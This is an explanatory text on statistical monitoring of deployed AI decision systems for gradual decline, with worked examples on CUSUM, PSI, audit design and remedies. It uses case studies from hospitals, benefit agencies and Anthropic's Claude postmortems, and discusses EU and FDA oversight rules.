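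Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used many charts in a simulation at two groups of British hospitals. They ran two commercial AI systems on stored chest X-rays and charted how often the AI reported each type of finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. They used separate charts to detect a doubling and a halving of the odds that the AI reported a finding. The team set each limit from 5,000 simulated series, so that every chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

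Four charts gave an alarm. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. For comparison, 80 independent charts with a 5% false alarm rate would produce four alarms on average if nothing had changed. The results cover only one of the two sites because the monitoring software had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, whereas monitoring for slow decline requires keeping records for years.

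The study also charted how often each of eight readers accepted the AI's findings. At one site, agreement rose over ten sessions from roughly 70% to a little over 80%, and a model that pooled the readers found the trend statistically significant (p = 0.020). No individual reader's chart crossed its limit, but with only 180 cases per reader, the charts could easily have missed a real change. One reader's agreement was falling, so the pooled trend doesn't describe everyone. Luis and colleagues add that without true labels, they can't tell whether the readers had become complacent or had rightly learned to trust the AI.

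Even with tests that allow constant checking, running many tests at once raises the chance of a false alarm. Timans and colleagues monitor many possible decision thresholds at once and note that their guarantee applies to each threshold over time, not to all of them together. Someone who tests 20 groups this way and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can set δ to 0.25% for each group. In the betting version, each alarm would then require $400 instead of $20.

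### When the labels get worse too

Every test in this section can fail if the labels get worse as the system does. Suppose the auditors in the running example recognise every error at first, but the share they recognise falls by one percentage point a week. The error rate they record rises to 2.45% in week 30, then falls to 2.2% by week 52, when the true rate is 4.6%. The CUSUM's expected path crosses its limit in week 25 instead of week 14. If the share fell a little faster, to 80% in week 10 and 57% in week 30, the recorded rate would stay at or below 2% and the expected path would never leave zero.

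Confidence sequences don't help when reviewers miss errors, because their guarantees cover only recorded losses, and a missed error is recorded as a loss of zero. Human labels can't correct an AI judge either if the people who supply them have started to accept the same mistakes. The organisation therefore needs a separate check on its auditors. It can regularly include old cases whose answers are well established in their work and run a second CUSUM on the share they get wrong. If that chart gives an alarm, a flat error rate on the first chart is no longer evidence that the system is sound.

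## Using early signs when outcomes arrive late

The best evidence of a decline is a rise in the true error rate, but the outcomes needed to measure it can take weeks or years to arrive. An organisation can find some problems sooner by monitoring the data its computers record with each decision. If a laboratory feed breaks, for example, a count of missing inputs can reveal it the same day. These early signs can show that something has changed, but not that decisions have got worse.

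| Early sign | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Broken or delayed data feeds | Values that arrive on time but are wrong |
| Distribution of inputs | A new mix of cases | New right answers for the same kinds of case |
| Spread of scores | Input changes that affect the model's output | Input changes whose effects on the score cancel out |
| Share of each decision | A jump in refusals, for example | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals that rise together |
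| Stated confidence | More borderline cases | Confident mistakes |
| Complaints and appeals | Faults that people notice and object to | Errors in people's favour, and harm they don't know about |

### Missing and late inputs

The simplest check counts how many expected inputs are empty when the system decides and measures how old the others are. It often reveals a fault that someone can repair, but it can't detect a wrong value. In Allegheny County, the software fault that distorted the child-welfare scores replaced real values with zeros, so a count of empty fields might have missed it.

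Missing inputs also often do no harm. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes live models at Meta with tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for an input dropped by more than 30%. So many alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Many inputs matter little to the prediction or nearly duplicate others, so a model can lose one and perform as well as before.

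The researchers then built a monitor that groups related inputs and raises an alarm only when a whole group behaves unusually. They tested it on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. On average, its precision, the share of alarms that pointed to a real performance problem, was 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The monitor suits sudden faults better than slow decline, because two of the three kinds of failure it had to predict were changes from the previous seven days' average.

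### A measure of changing inputs

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to measure how far an input's distribution has moved from its baseline. The analyst divides the cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups,

(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender compares this month's applicants with those in its baseline.

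| Income group | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |

The total is about 0.14. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and higher values as a large one.

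The PSI doesn't show whether the new mix is harder for the system. Suppose a baseline audit found error rates of 5%, 2% and 1% in the low, middle and high groups. If those rates still hold, the change in mix raises the overall error rate from 2.1% to 2.7%. If the rates were reversed, at 1%, 2% and 5%, the same change would lower the overall rate from 3.3% to 2.7%, and the PSI would still be 0.14.

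This calculation is a simple form of importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled baseline cases of the kinds that have become more common. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without new labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed.

Small samples can also raise the PSI by chance. With ten groups, a large baseline and no drift, it averages roughly nine divided by the number of current cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift and set the alarm at a PSI of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the alarm went off every day. It went off on about 12 days with 150 cases a day, on one or two days with 200, and on fewer than one with 250.

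### Scores and decisions

Changes in a model's inputs show up in its scores only if they affect the prediction, so a monitor of the scores should raise fewer alarms about irrelevant changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this on two models that classify chest X-rays. They first altered the numbers that each model calculates internally from an image, without changing its answers. A monitor of these internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none.

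The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. A shift in the average predicted probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but an internal signal best indicated loss of ranking ability. Both models had performed below the standard the researchers set in advance, so the exact figures may not apply to better models.

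Managers can easily understand the share of cases that receive each decision. If a benefits system that usually refuses 20% of claims starts refusing 30%, someone should find out why. But the share stays the same if 100 people wrongly lose a benefit and 100 others wrongly gain one.

Some systems, such as the veterans' risk score, flag a fixed share of cases by design. That score always puts about a tenth of patients in the high-risk group. Its average predicted risk didn't reveal the decline either. Kolla and colleagues report that the average was 3.7% in both the first and last years, while the actual rate fell to 3.0%. Monitoring the inputs would have detected a shift, but when the researchers rebuilt the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined at least as much.

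### Estimating errors from stated confidence

If a system is calibrated, about 5% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence should be wrong. Its estimated error rate is therefore the average of (1 − confidence) over all its decisions.

| Stated confidence | Decisions in baseline week | Expected errors | Decisions in later week | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 80 | 7,000 | 70 |
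| 95% | 1,500 | 75 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 85% | 500 | 75 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 230 | 10,000 | 320 |

The estimate rises from 2.3% to 3.2% before anyone has checked a single later decision.

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two variants. One takes the change in average confidence as the change in accuracy. The other uses labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold, then counts every new case below it as an error. A third approach, in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020), replaces the system's stated confidence with its accuracy on labelled cases in the same confidence band. For example, if only 97% of decisions made with 99% confidence were right, the analyst uses 97%.

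The third approach corrects for overconfidence that a system had from the start, but not for overconfidence that develops later. If the error rate in the top band rises from 1% to 3% by the later week, that week has 460 errors, but the estimate is still 320.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal new right answers

Suppose a benefits system refuses everyone who earns more than a certain limit. Parliament raises the limit, but nobody updates the software. Of the 10,000 people who apply each week, 500 now qualify but are still refused, which adds five percentage points to the error rate. The same kinds of people apply as before, and the system gives them the same scores and decisions with the same confidence.

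No monitor of these data can detect the change, for the following reasons:

1. The monitor calculates its result only from the inputs and the system's outputs.
2. An unchanged system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever the right answers are.
3. If the distribution of inputs also stays the same, the monitor receives statistically identical data before and after the law changes.
4. Its chance of raising an alarm is therefore the same in both periods. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 5% chance of detecting the change, however many decisions are now wrong.

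Adding more monitors of the same data doesn't help, because this argument applies to any combination of them.

Even when the inputs do change, a monitor can miss the harm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that generates many slightly different versions of a model's predictions and raises an alarm if these disagree with the model's usual answers more often on new cases than on baseline ones. With batches of 50 cases, it detected harmful changes in 69% to 99% of trials on three standard datasets. But the researchers prove that if a harmful change doesn't increase how much these versions can disagree with the usual answers, the chance of detecting it is low whenever the false alarm rate is low.

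### Complaints and appeals

Complaints and appeals can reveal that the right decisions have changed, because the people affected may know things the system doesn't record. For example, some of the 500 refused applicants will have read about the new earnings limit.

Complaints are most useful for detecting faults that seriously affect a few people. Suppose an update wrongly stops 30 people's payments in a week with 10,000 decisions. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would include about three of the wrongly stopped payments. If a third of the 30 people complain, staff receive ten complaints about the same problem. Someone has to sort complaints by subject to notice the pattern, since ten more would hardly change a weekly total of several hundred.

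The number of complaints, like a count of reviewers' corrections, is hard to interpret. It depends on how many errors occur and how likely the affected people are to notice them and complain. The Australian software gave some job seekers two days too few to reconnect with employment services. They had little reason to suspect a mistake, and the fault lasted almost four years.

Staff reports have similar gaps. A fault that leads to one report at each of ten hospitals may look like bad luck at every one. Nash and colleagues recommend monitoring adverse events both locally and nationally to detect such patterns.

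### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

In a July 2026 study, Kopanitsa compared early signs with later outcomes for four clinical AI systems in real use. The systems ran unchanged for the 18 to 24 months of follow-up, and each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

The study used AUROC, the AUC mentioned earlier, to measure how well the model ranked patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.82 means the model ranks 82 of 100 such pairs correctly. Because only the order matters, halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged.

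The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. The analyst fits the equation

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), *a* is the intercept and *b* is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. Suppose a model gives one patient a 5% risk and another a 40% risk. With a slope of 0.71, if the 5% is correct, the second patient's true risk is about 24%.

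The table gives the AUROC and slope before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that. The last column shows how long the true outcomes usually took to arrive.

| System and what it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
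| C: a diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened while ranking had hardly changed. This is a serious problem for estimates based on stated confidence, because they depend on calibration. System D fits the pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when the 95% interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

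Kopanitsa then tested which early indicators were associated with worse calibration. The coefficients below are standardised. Zero means no association, and a negative coefficient means the slope was lower when the indicator was higher.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
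| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Alert acknowledgements and overrides | −0.07 | −0.06 | – | – |

In all four systems, missing inputs were more strongly associated with the decline than either measure of population change was. In A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and clinical notes. Only these two systems had override logs. Overrides were weakly associated with the decline, and the associations could have been due to chance. Weak associations would be expected if the number of overrides depends on clinicians' attention as well as on the model's errors, but the study didn't measure attention.

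The results are associations, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Each system contributed only 18 to 24 monthly observations, and two things that change steadily over time will appear related even if neither affects the other. The main pooled analysis adjusted for time, which reduces this risk. Treatment prompted by high scores could also have distorted the slope, which Kopanitsa acknowledges but didn't model.

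The study covers only one organisation and leaves out systems that developers retrained or adjusted, so it can't show how the early signs behave after updates. It reports that missing and late data changed before or alongside calibration, but not how many weeks of warning they gave. The association with missing inputs was strongest in Systems A and B, where outcomes arrived within two weeks anyway. An early warning would be more useful for System C, but the association was weaker there.

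### Input drift without worse performance

Inputs can drift for years without much loss of performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths among hospital patients, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance fell little or not at all. They found that their disagreement monitor gave few false alarms at a planned false-alarm rate of 5%, while methods that detect any change in the data gave more. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes sales forecasts whose inputs and predictions shifted during one month while their accuracy stayed stable.

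Whether an alarm is false can depend on how people use the predictions. Williams and colleagues trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters, but the average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the original data. Someone who used the model only to rank patients would have had 23 alarms even though the ranking had not worsened overall.

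But the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The daily forecast of beds needed went from almost exact to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds, so the alarms were justified for a manager who used the forecast to plan beds. Williams and colleagues ran this as a simulation on stored records. There is less evidence from live use. Cook, Klug and colleagues, who monitor 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, note in *State of the AI* (2026) that few reports describe practical experience.

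Some drift alarms lead to improvements. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its label-free monitor found shifts in the data, including in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the models when drift appeared improved their performance during the pandemic. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* adds that tracking performance alone can miss changes in the inputs, so hospitals should monitor both.

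### Where to send the auditors

An early sign is most useful when it identifies cases that people should check. Suppose laboratory results start to arrive late for 500 of a system's 10,000 weekly decisions, and the error rate among those 500 rises from 2% to 6%. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would include about 50 of them, with about three errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. If auditors check 200 of the affected cases instead, they should find about 12 errors rather than four, which is much stronger evidence that the error rate has risen.

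Moving 200 of the 1,000 weekly audits to the suspect cases raises the standard error of the overall error rate, estimated from the remaining 800 random audits, only from 0.44 to about 0.5 percentage points. If the suspect cases are no worse than the others, the organisation should record that too, so that after a year or two it will know how often each early sign is a false alarm in its own work.

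An early sign can also pick out individual cases. In the British chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and most had a visible problem such as poor positioning. We can learn little about drift from the count, because they had set the threshold so that nearly a tenth of the images would exceed it anyway. They also didn't test whether the AI made more mistakes on the flagged images, but an audit could.

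The random audits have to continue even when none of the early signs shows a problem. After the change in the earnings limit, the software's inputs, scores and decisions would all look normal. But in 800 random audits, auditors who apply the new limit should find about 40 of the 500 applicants wrongly refused in the first week.

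## Acting on an alarm

An alarm means that the recorded error rate has risen, either because the system has got worse or because something about the audits has changed. The organisation should save the current version of the system, its settings, its logs and the inputs it received before repairing anything. A hasty repair can destroy the evidence that investigators need to find the cause and identify the people harmed.

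### Checking the monitor first

Suppose the audited error rate has risen from 2.0% to 4.6%. The auditors may have become stricter or started using a new definition of an error. An analyst can test this by mixing 1,000 baseline cases into the auditors' current work. If the auditors now find errors in about 46 of those cases instead of the original 20, they are applying a stricter standard, and the system may not have become less accurate.

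The sampling may also have changed. Suppose decisions to stop someone's income make up 10% of all decisions and are wrong 11% of the time, while the rest are wrong 1% of the time. The overall error rate is then 2.0%. If a software change raises the share of these decisions in the sample to 36%, the audited error rate will be 4.6% even though the system performs as well as before. Comparing the mix of cases in the sample with the mix of all decisions would reveal the fault.

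Outcomes that arrive at different speeds can mislead in a similar way. Customers report card fraud within weeks, but a bank may wait months before it counts an undisputed payment as honest. If analysts use only settled cases, fraud will be overrepresented in the latest month's data. They should compare each month's cases at the same age.

Auditors can check extra cases to rule out chance as the cause of an alarm, but a small extra audit can wrongly clear the system. In week 14 of the running example, about when the CUSUM gives its alarm, the true error rate is only 2.7%. If auditors confirm the alarm only when another 1,000 cases contain at least 30 errors, they have about a 30% chance of confirming it. With 3,000 cases and a threshold of 75 errors, the chance is about 77%, and an unchanged system would reach the threshold only about 3% of the time.

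These checks need a deadline. If the decisions can do serious harm, the organisation should protect people while it investigates, for example by having staff decide the most serious cases themselves.

### Running two versions on the same cases

If the monitor is sound, an analyst next separates the effect of updates from the effect of changes in the cases. Auditors establish the right answers through a blind audit of recent cases. The analyst then runs the stored original version and the current version on those cases and compares both sets of results with the auditors' answers.

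Suppose the original version was wrong on 2.0% of baseline cases and is wrong on 3.2% of recent ones, while the current version is wrong on 4.6% of the same recent cases. The original version has not changed, so its increase of 1.2 percentage points (3.2 − 2.0) comes from the change in the cases. Both versions were tested on the same recent cases, so the difference of 1.4 points between them (4.6 − 3.2) comes from the updates.

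Running the current version on the baseline cases as well gives a fuller picture. Suppose it is wrong on 2.6% of them:

| Version | Baseline cases | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Current | 2.6% | 4.6% |

The updates lowered performance by 0.6 points on the stored cases and by 1.4 points on the new ones. If the developers had tested only on the stored cases, they would have seen less than half of the drop on new cases.

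Small samples make this division uncertain. On 1,000 recent cases, the original version makes 32 errors and the current version makes 46. If exactly one version is right on 30 of those cases, the 95% interval for the effect of the updates is 0.3 to 2.5 points. The interval for the effect of the changed cases is 0.1 to 2.3 points, even with a baseline of 10,000 cases. With 3,000 recent cases, the intervals narrow to 0.8 to 2.0 points and 0.5 to 1.9 points.

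"Changed cases" can include late data or a new law as well as different people. The analyst should run the original version twice, once on the inputs it would have received at the time and once on the completed records. If its error rate is 3.2% on the original inputs and 2.3% on the completed records, missing or late data account for about 0.9 of the 1.2 points. Running it only on completed records would hide that problem. To measure the effect of a new rule, auditors can judge some recent cases under both the old rule and the new one.

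If the updates caused the decline in performance, the analyst can look for the one that caused most of it. With twelve stored updates, the analyst can test the middle one and then keep halving the remaining range, which takes at most four runs. This search works only if a single update caused most of the decline. If every update did a little harm, the analyst has to run them all, which takes little work once auditors have supplied the right answers.

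### Choosing a remedy

**Returning to an earlier version** is often the fastest remedy when updates caused the decline. In the example, it would reduce the weekly errors in 10,000 decisions from 460 to 320, but not to the original 200, because the cases have changed too. It also undoes the good updates. If one of them brought the system into line with a new law, undoing it would make some decisions unlawful.

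After an alarm, staff can **narrow the system's use** by deciding the riskiest cases themselves. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly decisions contain half of the 460 errors. If staff decide those 1,000 cases without the system, 230 errors remain in the other 9,000, plus any that the staff make. At eight minutes a case, this takes 133 hours a week. This approach doesn't work if the errors are spread evenly or if nobody can tell in advance which cases are risky.

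**Restoring fuller review.** Suppose staff used to review 20% of decisions and catch 80% of the errors in them, so 168 of the 200 weekly errors escaped. If weekly errors rise to 460, staff would have to review about 79% of decisions to keep escaped errors at 168, which would take about 1,060 hours a week instead of 270. If they now catch only 60% of the errors in the decisions they review, 184 would escape even if they reviewed everything. Managers should therefore test the reviewers with seeded cases before relying on them, especially if the extra work leaves less time for each case.

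**Retraining a learned model** on new data can help it adapt when the cases or the right answers have changed. But many organisations would take their training labels from past decisions, including wrong ones that reviewers approved. Suppose 460 of 10,000 decisions were wrong and reviewers corrected 40% of them. The other 276 enter the training data as right answers. A model that reproduces those labels perfectly will be wrong 2.8% of the time but score 100% when tested on the same kind of labels.

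Consistent labeling mistakes don't partly cancel out in training as scattered ones do. If the system misapplies a rule in 300 cases and reviewers correct only 30, nine tenths of the labels for those cases still contain the error, and training on them passes it to the new model. Blind audits produce fewer but better labels. The retrained model still has to pass the same tests as any other update.

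**Stopping the system** is the right choice if its decisions are unlawful or if the harm is severe and nothing else will reduce it quickly. But stopping can also do harm, because claimants may wait longer for money, patients may lose a useful warning, and staff who rarely decide cases unaided may be wrong more often than the system. An agency can sometimes stop only the harmful decisions. For example, a benefits system that wrongly refuses people could keep approving claims while staff decide every case it would refuse.

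These remedies work at different speeds, so an organisation may need several. It might return to an earlier version the same day, review the riskiest cases for a month and retrain once it has enough reliable labels.

### Finding and correcting past decisions

None of these remedies helps the people who have already received a wrong decision. An audit identifies only the errors in its sample, so the organisation has to search the rest of its records.

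Once the organization has repaired the system, it can run the repaired version on past cases and have staff check every case where the new answer differs from the original decision. If the answers differ in 15,000 of the running example's 520,000 decisions over a year, then at eight minutes per case, staff would need 2,000 hours to check them, compared with about 69,000 hours to decide every case again.

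The list will leave out errors that both versions make, so staff should also decide a random sample of the cases where the two versions agree. If 10 in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, roughly 5,000 more errors remain among the 505,000 cases that the list left out.

The search for wrong decisions should start from when the decline began, not from the alarm date, because errors accumulate between the two. If the start is unclear, analysts can audit stored cases month by month, working backward until the error rate returns to the baseline.

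For each wrong decision, the organisation should first end any continuing harm, such as a weekly deduction, and then restore what the person lost. It should contact those affected itself, since many won't know anything went wrong. It also has to correct the records it sent to other organisations and the labels in its own training data. Wrong approvals need a separate policy, because reclaiming money from someone who spent it in good faith can do more harm than the original mistake.

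### Who can stop the system

The people who see an alarm often can't act on it. Gaube and colleagues describe two layers of oversight in addition to real-time oversight of individual decisions. In a hospital, a developer might watch for drift across many cases and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might order the retraining. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

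Before launch, the organisation should decide who may pause the system, who replaces that person during absences, how soon they must respond, and what happens if nobody does. In Australia, the unlawful cancellations continued for almost ten months after the department learned of the problem, partly because continuing required no new decision. If a confirmed serious alarm paused the system by default, someone would have to justify keeping it running. Restarting should require evidence that the repair works and approval from someone other than the person who made it.

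Even a person with authority may ignore an alarm if most earlier ones were false, as when Meta's engineers silenced their alerts about missing data. If a team receives 50 alarms a year and two are real, someone who dismisses every alarm will be right 96% of the time. One solution is to have two levels, where a first alarm leads only to a larger audit and a confirmed alarm leads to action. Anyone who dismisses an alarm should record the reason and a date to check again, and the original baseline should stay in place.

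### Three overlapping faults in Claude

A case from the AI company Anthropic shows how several faults at once can confuse a diagnosis. It concerns Claude, a general language model that answers questions and writes software, and not a system that decides benefits or loans. The faults were also sudden, not gradual. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the company traced them to the software and servers that run its models:

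| Introduced in 2025 | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The system sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts | Fix released on 4 September; two of three platform rollouts complete by 16 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely text probable | Change undone on 2 September |
| 25–26 August | A software bug could remove the most likely next word from consideration | Change undone on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

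In early August, users began to report worse answers, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Some users who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others received code with obvious mistakes.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had sent 500 test requests through the same route, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to change an average score noticeably. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed work among its servers made the fault worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of requests to that model. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong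 kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. Willison (2025) quotes a late-August notice in which the company attributed about two and a half days of worse answers from Claude Opus 4.1 to a single software release. Anthropic undid the release for that model, but according to the postmortem's dates, Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted text until 2 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in the incident log of *Model output quality* (2025). Finding one cause is therefore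 not enough to close an investigation, and someone also has to check that the symptoms have stopped in every version and on every platform.

The third fault had been hidden by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and its removal exposed the deeper bug. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, so running each test case once would not have been a reliable check.

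All of this could have happened without any change to the underlying model. Comparing two stored versions of the model on a test computer could have missed all three faults, because they arose in the systems that delivered the answers. Anthropic later developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

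Users again noticed a decline before the company's tests did in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April that year, traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code normally spent reasoning. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and the company reversed it on 7 April.
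- On 26 March, an attempt to save computing introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which harmed the quality of code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed the second fault in most sessions of the command-line version. The third change had passed several weeks of testing, and engineers found its harm only when they removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

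In response, the company required broad evaluations of every change to Claude Code's instructions and planned to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers use. It also planned longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, while users assumed that they were at fault. Both postmortems are the company's own accounts, but they include unflattering details.

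### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that decide on public benefits or assess people's credit.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the amended Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice unexpected performance, override the output and halt the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not prevent it.

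The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for slow drift, because in a year-long decline the logs from the first months could be gone before anyone starts looking for the people affected.

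The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

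Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed Articles 14, 20 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, and the general starting date in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) is 2 August 2026. But Article 72 checks compliance with requirements that are not yet in force, so it probably has little practical effect for now.

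The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the new duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender's model introduced in November 2027 could therefore get worse for years without coming under these duties if its design stayed much the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

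None of these four articles sets a minimum detection rate for reviewers, a share of decisions to review, an audit size or a maximum acceptable decline. Article 14 comes closest. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, it normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each noticed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop 64%, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure these rates. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but only one of those requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

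### US rules for planned changes to medical AI

In 2019, the FDA proposed agreeing updates to medical software in advance. Its final guidance on the idea, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices that use AI. If the agency authorises a manufacturer's plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

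Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that, under the December 2024 version of the guidance, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not itself create legally enforceable duties.

The FDA is still working out its approach to newer systems. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

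A change plan covers updates the manufacturer intends to make. It doesn't require a hospital to check whether an unchanged device has become less accurate for the hospital's patients, or how many of the device's errors doctors there catch.
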